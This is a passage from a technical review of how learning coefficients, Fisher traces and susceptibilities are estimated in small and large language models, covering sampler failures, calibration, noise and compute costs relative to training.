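The gain Fisher does detect it, and needs only a few forward passes per component. Its correlation of 0.97 is less surprising than it looks, because scaling an output down by a few per cent is a small ablation. Once the gain Fisher was added as a control, the Fisher trace's correlation with changes in causal effect dropped from 0.51 to 0.07. A full ablation also takes only a forward pass, so where researchers can ablate a component on the relevant data, these results give them little reason to estimate its geometry instead. Ji and colleagues argue for the geometric quantities because an ablation depends on what replaces the output (zero,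 an average, or a value from another text), whereas the gain Fisher and the count need no replacement value.

### Cautions about reading one component's curve

A component's Fisher trace can change while its own weights stay the same, because the trace also depends on the component's inputs and on how later layers use its output. To separate these influences, Ji and colleagues built hybrid networks from pairs of checkpoints, taking the component's own weights from one and the earlier or later layers from the other. Changes in the component's own weights accounted for only 21 per cent of the attributed change in the trace. Late in training, the trace rose almost entirely because the inputs changed, while changes in the components' own weights would have lowered it slightly. Refined LLC curves for single heads may have the same problem, since freezing the other weights during sampling doesn't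 stop them from changing between checkpoints.

The choice of units can determine whether a curve rises or falls. In units of the final weights, half the Fisher trace of the third layer's MLP fell from 2.80 at the start of training to 0.51 at the end. In units of the weights at each checkpoint, it rose from 0.125 to 0.506. Both choices are valid and would give the same exact λ, but they give different results for the estimates that can be computed in practice.

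The choice of units also affects the comparison of components at the end of training. The sampled estimate had a rank correlation with causal effect of 0.64 on the bracket strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. With unscaled weights, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.56. The weaker agreement on natural text is hard to interpret because that text contained only 177 closing brackets to score and the researchers had not identified the circuit there.

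Component-by-component readings could also miss a computation that several heads share. The eight heads in the first layer, for example, can compensate for one another. At step 32,000, switching off all eight lowered the network's preference for the correct closing bracket by 2.80, measured as a difference in logits (the scores that the network turns into probabilities). Switching them off one at a time gave drops that added up to only 0.078. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with the summed effect of the single ablations (0.71) but not with the effect of the joint ablation (0.03).

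### How far ordinary samplers stray

In all these measurements, Ji and colleagues kept the samples within a region where the predictions barely change. They also tested whether SGLD, the usual sampler, stays in such a region without that constraint. They ran it at four checkpoints on five components and the full network, with two chains for each of the 24 combinations.

| Settings | Median distance moved, in typical weight sizes | Chains that preserved the predictions | Loss of the full network on closing brackets (1.38 before sampling) |
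|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues' own SGLD sweep, with γ at most 0.1 | 4.8 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, step size 0.00001 | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, step size 0.0001 | 6.9 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| γ = 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The two middle rows use the settings of a standard software library for LLC estimation. Their distances come almost entirely from the noise. After s steps of size η, noise alone moves each weight with a standard deviation of about √(ηs). For 160 steps of size 0.00001, that is 0.04, about three times the size of a typical weight in these matrices.

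A uniform guess over the model's 50,304 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so in the first row the sampler was measuring a network that had lost nearly everything it had learned. In the second row, the gradient part of SGLD trained the network on the small batch of bracket strings, and the loss fell below its starting value. The estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, with a median of −172.

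Stronger localization did not solve the problem. To keep a chain within a twentieth of the typical weight size, γ would have to be about 700,000. At that strength the loss has almost no influence on where the samples go, so the result would describe the Gaussian that holds them in place. A much higher inverse temperature would give the loss more influence, but when Ji and colleagues tried a more careful sampler at high inverse temperatures, it often failed its convergence checks. They got the count from the eigenvalues instead.

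These findings cast serious doubt on whether SGLD estimates on large models measure local geometry. They don't prove that every earlier estimate is wrong, because the tests cover one model and one narrow task, and how far the samples move depends on the step size, the chain length and the size of the weights. Researchers could check a particular study by recording how far its samples moved and how much the predictions changed, which takes little extra work once the samples exist.

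### What a straying sampler picks up

Ji and colleagues had already run their SGLD sweep on every component at every checkpoint, so they could examine what information such estimates contain. For the full network, the estimate had a correlation of −0.99 with the ordinary loss on the closing brackets across the 154 checkpoints, which is close to what the critics claim.

The reason is simple. If sampling wrecks the network so badly that it ends up with roughly the same loss M from any checkpoint, the estimate is

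nβ · (M − loss at the checkpoint)

which is the loss curve upside down. A constant M explained 92 per cent of the variation for strings with four bracket types and 86 per cent for strings with two. After step 2,000 these figures fell to 49 and 18 per cent, so the likeness came largely from the steep early fall in the loss.

The estimates for single components contained information beyond the loss. Ji and colleagues used a probe on the second layer to read how far back the most recent open bracket is. The network learns this distance during training, so the probe's accuracy tracks that learning. With the time trend removed, the components' SGLD estimates had a median correlation of 0.60 with the probe's accuracy, compared with −0.01 for the same components' squared gradient norms and 0.02 for their ablation effects.

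This is one of the few direct comparisons of an LLC-style estimate with the gradient norm, and the gradient norm did much worse. The weight norm did much better than the gradient norm: the inverse of the typical weight size had a correlation of 0.51 with the probe's curve, and computing it requires no sampling. With time, loss and weight size held fixed, the SGLD estimate kept a correlation of 0.46 for four bracket types and 0.24 for two. For changes from one checkpoint to the next, the correlation was close to zero, so the estimate followed a slow trend and could not have shown when the network learned the quantity.

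Part of this trend comes from the quartic term of the loss. If one averages over random directions z and their opposites, the terms with odd powers cancel, and the average loss at radius r is

r²A + r⁴B + smaller terms

Here A is half the Fisher trace, and B measures how much faster than a parabola the loss rises. A negative B means the loss levels off. For the loss ½u² + u⁴, A is 1/2 and B is 3, so at a radius of 0.1 the quartic term adds 6 per cent to the quadratic one. Ji and colleagues isolated B by comparing the loss along the same directions at radii r and r/2, which removes the quadratic part exactly.

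With A held fixed, B had a correlation of 0.50 with a component's SGLD estimate. This makes sense because the SGLD samples go far enough for the quartic term to matter. But B is a poor guide to what a component does. Relative to A, B peaked between steps 128 and 512 and then declined, in nearly the same way throughout the network. In levels, its correlation with a component's causal effect was −0.24. Most of the information these estimates add beyond curvature seems to be a trend shared across the whole model.

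Higher-order terms were more informative for pairs of components. Ji and colleagues measured how much changing one component's output alters the network's response to changing another's, after removing what the two separate responses could account for. This interaction correlated at about 0.15 with the part of a joint ablation's effect that the single ablations do not explain, compared with 0.05 for control pairs. The association is weak, but it persisted on three new sets of strings with the pair's Fisher information, the task loss and the training step held fixed. The measurement uses forward passes with rescaled outputs and does not require sampling weights.

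### Compressing models of up to 6.9 billion weights

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of LLC estimates on language models. It covers Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compares the LLC with how well each checkpoint withstands compression.

The main form of compression was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values. A network with many free directions should tolerate coarser rounding. For d weights and an allowed rise in loss of ε, a volume argument gives the number of bits needed per weight as roughly

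(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

For each checkpoint, Urdshals and colleagues looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. This number grew with the estimated LLC, and a linear fit had an R² of at least 0.98 over selected ranges of checkpoints.

Urdshals and colleagues present the fit as an independent check on LLC estimates at a scale where nobody knows the true values. The check is weaker than the R² suggests. The LLC rises steadily through training in all but the three smallest models, and when they plotted the critical number of values against the training step instead, the curves looked much the same. The step count, which requires no extra computation, therefore predicts the critical number similarly well within one training run. Showing that the LLC adds information would require holding the step and the loss fixed, as Ji and colleagues did, or comparing runs that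 reached the same loss by different routes. The one clear departure from the trend is also discouraging. When Urdshals and colleagues compressed the 6.9-billion-weight model by factorising its weight matrices, its compressibility levelled off late in training while the LLC continued to rise.

Because the rise is smooth, the larger models also seem to have no plateaus that could mark the boundaries of hidden stages, at least after step 2,000, when these measurements begin.

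How far the samples moved also matters. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300, which would let a weight that the loss does not constrain vary with a standard deviation of 1/√300, or 0.058, about four times the typical weight in Pythia-1B. But their chains for the largest models had only 100 steps and used a sampler that adapts its step sizes, so the samples may have stayed much closer to where they started. Either way, rounding the weights and measuring the loss is itself a perturbation test, and it needs no sampler.

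### Reweighting data for a nine-billion-parameter reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied susceptibilities to a nine-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models score answers so that developers can train a chatbot towards the ones people prefer. These models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. The researchers measured how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's losses on three parts of a benchmark. They then solved for the weights that should reduce the bias and retrained the model.

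| | Ordinary training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Hard part, where style points to the wrong answer | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Normal part, where styles match | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Easy part, where style points to the right answer | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The model relied less on style, as intended, and stayed about as accurate. This shows that susceptibilities can be useful at this scale, which is a stronger result than a correlation, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. The main comparisons are with ordinary training and with published figures for SteerRM, a method that edits a reward model's internal features without retraining it. SteerRM's best reported gain on the hard part was 13.2 points, compared with 14.2 here, but it was measured on a different model.

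Neither comparison includes a simpler way of choosing the weights, such as giving less weight to pairs in which people preferred the longer answer. Another option is to use the dot product between the gradient of the loss on a training pair and the gradient of the benchmark loss. When samples are spread evenly and very close to the checkpoint, both losses are nearly linear, and their covariance is r² times this dot product. In that limit, ranking training pairs by susceptibility would give the same order as ranking them by the dot product, much as the LLC estimate turns into the trace.

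Wang and colleagues also found that weights computed on the nine-billion-parameter model reduced the bias in models of two and 27 billion parameters from the same family, and to some extent in a model from another family. They take this as a sign that the weights reflect something in the data itself. If so, a rule based on the text of the answers might recover much of the gain.

The method did locate one problem that nobody had specified. The reweighted model got much worse at answering harmless requests in the benchmark's safety section. Wang and colleagues traced most of this decline to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the link by ablation.

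## What the estimates cost and how noisy they are

Hoogland and colleagues trained their three-million-weight language model in about six hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Estimating its LLC at all checkpoints took about 200 hours on the same kind of processor, roughly 33 times as long.

The number of sampling steps accounts for most of that ratio. Each estimate uses 20 chains, which are separate sampling runs from the same checkpoint, and each chain has 200 steps. An SGLD step takes about as much compute as a training step with the same batch size, and here both used batches of 100 texts. One estimate therefore takes about as much compute as 4,000 training steps, or 8 per cent of the 50,000-step run. Most of the study's analyses used a checkpoint every 100 steps, which gives 500 checkpoints over the full run. Estimates at all 500 would take about as much compute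 as two million training steps, or 40 times the training run.

For additional training runs, Hoogland and colleagues used fewer chains and reduced the estimation time to about 2 hours on a TPU (Google's AI chip), compared with 1.5 TPU-hours for training. They probably used fewer checkpoints too, since even one chain at each of 500 checkpoints would take 100,000 steps, twice as many as the training run.

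The regression network needs longer chains. Each checkpoint's estimate used ten chains of 5,000 steps, a tenth of the 500,000 steps in training, but with batches of 1,024 sequences instead of 256. Each estimate therefore processed 40 per cent as many sequences as the entire training run, and the estimates for all 190 checkpoints processed 76 times as many. The network is so small that this still took at most 72 hours on ordinary processors.

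### Long runs with few checkpoints

Hoogland and colleagues give the cost of a whole LLC curve as proportional to

S · C · T · log N

S is the compute per training step, C the number of chains, T the number of steps per chain and N the number of training steps. The logarithm appears because the checkpoints are evenly spaced in log time. Training takes S · N compute, so the compute for the curve becomes a smaller fraction of training compute as training gets longer. The table assumes 4,000 sampling steps per checkpoint and equal batch sizes.

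| Training steps | Checkpoints | Total sampling steps | Cost relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 500 | 2,000,000 | 40 times |
| 50,000 | 20 | 80,000 | 1.6 times |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 160,000 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 155 | 620,000 | 62% |

Large training runs use large batches. If the sampler works with a tenth of the batch size, the last two figures drop to 1.6 and 6.2 per cent.

However, 40 checkpoints spaced evenly in log time over a million steps could miss a short stage entirely. Each checkpoint comes at about 1.4 times the step number of the one before, while LM3, the short stage in which the language model's LLC dips, ended at only 1.3 times the step number where it began. Guaranteeing three checkpoints inside such a stage takes about 155 in total (last row of the table).

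The formula also assumes that the number of samples needed does not grow with model size. Hoogland and colleagues expect, but have not proven, that between a hundred and ten thousand samples are enough for a model of any size. They also say that the compute for LLC estimation grows roughly linearly with the number of weights, while the compute for the full Hessian grows quadratically. Researchers can also estimate the Hessian trace with linear compute, so LLC estimation has no advantage over it in this respect.

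### The price of susceptibilities

For susceptibilities, the researcher has to sample each component separately and measure the loss on the probe data at every sample. Baker and colleagues give the cost per checkpoint as

m · C · (T + kF)

The letters have new meanings here, with m as the number of components, C as the number of samples, T as the compute for a training step, k as the number of probe datasets and F as the compute for a forward pass. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes a third of the compute of a training step.

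In their small language model, they sampled each of the 16 heads and the whole network, for 17 rounds of sampling. With four chains of 200 steps per round, that is 13,600 samples per checkpoint, at a batch size of 64. Forward passes on about 15 probe datasets add five times the compute of the sampling step. In total, each checkpoint takes as much compute as about 52,000 ordinary training steps, slightly more than the 50,000 used to train the network. The reported time agrees well with this estimate. Ten A100s ran for about 20 hours each to cover 29 checkpoints, or 6.9 GPU-hours per checkpoint, while training took six.

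Baker and colleagues say that such an analysis typically takes a similar amount of compute to training. For this network it took about 33 times as much as training, although the ratio should be much lower for models with long training runs.

Susceptibilities for single tokens took less sampling, with 100 steps per chain and batches of 16, equivalent to about 1,100 training steps. But the researchers also had to compute losses on 160 texts from every probe dataset at each of the 6,800 samples, and those forward passes added the equivalent of about 54,000 training steps. Using fewer samples would therefore save far more compute than making each sampling step faster.

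The actual running time was much longer than this count implies. Baker and colleagues ran 16 A100s for 50 hours each. If this covered all four networks they trained, as their description suggests, one checkpoint of one network took 200 GPU-hours, while the count accounts for only about seven. Overhead, such as from using small batches and storing millions of token losses, may explain the difference. If so, better code could reduce it considerably.

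They also give prices for two larger models. Measuring susceptibilities for all 384 attention heads at a single checkpoint costs about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. Measuring them at 29 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B would cost about $145,000. Their preliminary work suggests that a subset of the heads may be enough.

Baker and colleagues argue that, apart from the sampling, the compute needed for susceptibilities scales similarly to that for ablation, which also needs forward passes for every component. That is correct, but susceptibilities need hundreds of sets of passes per component, while ablation needs one.

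### The same checkpoint with cheaper metrics

The next table compares the compute needed for these measurements with that for less demanding ones on the same language model. One unit is the compute for one training step on 100 texts. The figures are calculated assuming that evaluation passes use 512 texts, the size of the study's test set, and that each Hessian-vector product takes as much compute as two gradient computations.

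| Measurement at one checkpoint | Training steps | Share of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, recorded during training | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Weight norm of every block | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Loss at every position | 1.7 | 0.003% |
| Critical sharpness, six forward passes | 2 | 0.004% |
| Loss with each of 16 heads ablated in turn | 27 | 0.05% |
| Hessian trace by Hutchinson's method, 100 vectors | 200 | 0.4% |
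| LLC, 20 chains of 200 steps | 4,000 | 8% |
| Susceptibilities of 16 heads to 15 datasets | 52,000 | 104% |
| Susceptibilities of 16 heads to single tokens | 55,000 | 111% |

An LLC estimate thus takes about 20 times as much compute as a Hessian trace and over 2,000 times as much as the loss at every position. Recording the position losses at all 500 checkpoints takes less than a quarter of the compute of one LLC estimate. Researchers can still measure critical sharpness in large models whose code cannot compute the trace.

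Refined LLCs for all 16 heads would take more compute than anything in the table, because each head needs its own chains. At 4,000 steps per head, that is 64,000 steps per checkpoint. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) reports times for a four-layer transformer that trained in about an hour on one TPU. The LLC curve for a single head took about 15 minutes, so curves for all 32 heads would take about eight hours.

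### Calibration

These figures leave out the work of finding settings that give usable estimates. Hoogland and colleagues describe three ways in which sampling fails:

- If the gradient part of each step is too large, the chain becomes unstable and the estimate explodes.
- If the step size is too small, the estimate is still changing when the chain ends.
- If localization is too weak, the chain escapes to weights with a lower loss and the estimate turns negative.

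The usable range of step sizes can be narrow. On a quadratic loss with curvature μ, each SGLD step of size η multiplies the distance from the checkpoint by about 1 − ½η·nβ·μ, ignoring the noise and the pull of localization. The chain diverges when ½η·nβ·μ exceeds 2. With the language model's settings, η = 0.001 and nβ = 21.7, it diverges in any direction with curvature above about 184.

Making the step size a hundred times smaller would let the sampler handle much steeper directions, but noise alone would then move each weight only about 0.045 in 200 steps. Localization allows about 0.1, so the chain would end before it had explored the neighbourhood.

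The same calculation shows that following the theory more closely would take far more computation. The regression network's nβ would have to rise from 66.7 to about 76,000, and the step size would have to shrink by a factor of about 1,100 to keep the chain stable. The chain would then need about 1,100 times as many steps to explore the flat directions as far as it does now. One estimate already took 50,000 steps, so this is hardly practical even for a network with 51,717 weights.

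Hoogland and colleagues find workable settings by sweeping over step size, inverse temperature and localization strength. Their published grid for the regression network has 144 combinations. Running one 4,000-step chain for each combination at a single checkpoint would take 576,000 steps, more than the training run. They also check the chosen settings at earlier checkpoints, because chains can diverge there even with settings that work well at the end of training. Researchers may be able to reuse settings for similar networks instead of repeating the sweep for each run.

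To recognise failures, they plot a running estimate of the LLC against the number of steps in the chain. In a good chain the estimate levels off, and the three failures are usually easy to see, but the plot can't show that the level is correct.

Some ways of saving compute also change what the estimate measures. Hoogland and colleagues recommend setting nβ to m/log m, where m is the sampler's batch size. This gives 21.7 for a batch of 100, but only 5.8 for a batch of 16. Someone who follows this rule and reduces the batch size to save compute also raises the temperature, so the new estimates aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Hoogland and colleagues avoid this problem with another way of saving compute, which is to reuse the losses from the gradient steps instead of evaluating each sample on the full dataset.

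### Reused random seeds

Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed before each checkpoint, so the sampler uses the same batches and noise at every checkpoint. When they used separate seeds instead, the curve had the same overall shape but more jitter, mainly towards the end of training.

Suppose each estimate has an error with standard deviation s, and the errors at two checkpoints have correlation ρ. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of

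s · √(2(1 − ρ))

For the regression network, s is about 4.2. Separate seeds make ρ zero and give the 5.9 mentioned earlier, but if a shared seed raises ρ to 0.9, the figure falls to 1.9. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so the same noise probably affects both estimates similarly, and much of it cancels in the difference between them. This makes it easier to measure how the LLC changes from one checkpoint to the next.

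However, each single estimate still has an error of 4.2. A smooth curve can lie too high or too low over a long stretch without looking wrong. The shared error also changes slowly as the network changes, which can add a gentle slope or bend that looks like development. This affects stage boundaries, since they depend on the slope. Computing the whole curve several times with different seeds would show which plateaus remain, but would take several times as much compute.

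The noise falls only with the square root of the number of chains, so reducing it by adding chains takes a lot of compute. The LLC rose by 3.56 in LR5, the regression network's last stage. For that rise to be twice the standard deviation of the difference between two estimates with separate seeds, each checkpoint would need about 111 chains instead of 10, or 555,000 steps per estimate. Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints also reduces the noise and takes less compute, but it makes the timing less precise.

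The same trade-off affects the extra language-model runs. In three of the five runs, the LLC curve splits the last stage, LM5, in two. The extra runs used fewer chains, and the estimates are noisiest late in training, so it is hard to tell whether the additional boundary is real.

In susceptibility estimates, the noise is shared across tokens. With four chains of 100 steps, each head has 400 samples, and successive samples in a chain are similar. If those 400 carried as much information as 80 independent samples, the estimate of a true correlation of zero would typically be off by about 0.11. Measuring more tokens does not reduce this error, because all tokens use the same 400 sets of weights. If the sampled weights happen to predict repeated sequences poorly, the error will affect all repeated sequences together and could resemble a pattern. The agreement between independently trained networks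 is therefore better evidence for the induction-circuit result than the large number of tokens. Baker and colleagues name sampling quality as their main limitation and say that the effect of the SGLD settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood.

### Testing samplers against known answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices. These networks are useful for a benchmark because their exact learning coefficients are known. The largest network had about 100 million weights. For each estimate, the researchers ran one chain of 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90 per cent.

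They compared plain SGLD with two adaptive versions, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, and two samplers that use momentum. RMSProp-SGLD divides the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradient, so steep directions get smaller steps. Adam-SGLD does the same and also averages the gradient over recent steps.

All five samplers could get the average right at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs failed numerically at those step sizes. The adaptive versions were accurate over a wider range, and their estimates varied less. They were also better at ranking networks by LLC, which matters more than the absolute value when tracking training.

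Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-SGLD partly because its failures are obvious. If the step size is too large, it returns either no number or one far above the theoretical maximum, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number with no warning. They saw the same difference when they estimated the LLC of one head in the four-layer transformer, although the correct value is unknown in that case. Testing two samplers at four step sizes each for this one head produced eight curves and took about two hours of sampling, twice as long as training the model.

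The samplers' errors also depended on how degenerate the weights were. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive versions overestimated it at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Both kinds of error would exaggerate a fall in the LLC as a network moved towards more degenerate weights. The direction of a large fall would still be right, but its size would be unreliable. Hitchcock and Hoogland could make this comparison only in networks with up to about 10,000 weights, where the momentum samplers did best overall.

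The benchmark is good evidence that sampling can recover a learning coefficient, but its conditions were easier than those of a real training run. Every chain started at an exact minimum, which most checkpoints are not. The temperature followed the theory, with nβ at about 72,000, and the chains were 250 times as long as those for the small language model. Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy that other networks can have. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that no existing theorem explains why the samplers work. The usual convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and even a two-layer linear network exceeds it.

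A better sampler reduces compute mainly through fewer failed runs and less calibration, since each step still needs a gradient. Researchers can save more compute by taking fewer steps, as Urdshals and colleagues did on their largest models, or by avoiding sampling altogether, as Ji and colleagues did for their count of constrained directions.

### When the price is worth paying

The case for running these estimates is strongest after training, on selected checkpoints. Twenty LLC estimates for the small language model would take as much compute as 1.6 training runs, or about ten GPU-hours, which is little for a research project. Wang and colleagues took this approach in their embryology study, whose main plots show susceptibilities at four checkpoints, each at or near the end of a stage that earlier work had identified.

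Choosing checkpoints from bumps in the loss or the gradient norm saves money, but it can only reveal more about changes that those metrics already show. Looking for changes that those metrics miss requires a grid of checkpoints chosen without regard to them, and enough saved checkpoints to refine the grid later. Storage is a modest expense for small networks. The 5,000 snapshots of the language model would take about 67 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. For a model with a billion weights, 155 snapshots would take about 620 gigabytes.

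Continuous measurement during training is much harder to justify at present. If each estimate takes 4,000 sampling steps and sampling uses the same batch size as training, limiting the extra compute to 1 per cent of training would allow one estimate every 400,000 training steps. A single chain of 200 sampling steps would allow one every 20,000 training steps, but with about 4.5 times the noise. The LM3 stage lasted only 2,000 training steps, so three full estimates within it would take 12,000 sampling steps, or six times the compute of the stage.

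Total compute is a bigger obstacle than speed, because the 20 chains can run in parallel on separate machines while training continues. But developers need to find suitable sampler settings before the run begins, and they can identify a plateau only with estimates from both before and after it. For live monitoring, the gradient norm, the loss on many kinds of tokens and perhaps critical sharpness provide much more useful information for the compute they use. An LLC estimate could still be worthwhile when one of these metrics changes unexpectedly and the developers have to decide whether to continue training, because a few hours of sampling use little compute compared with the rest of a large run.
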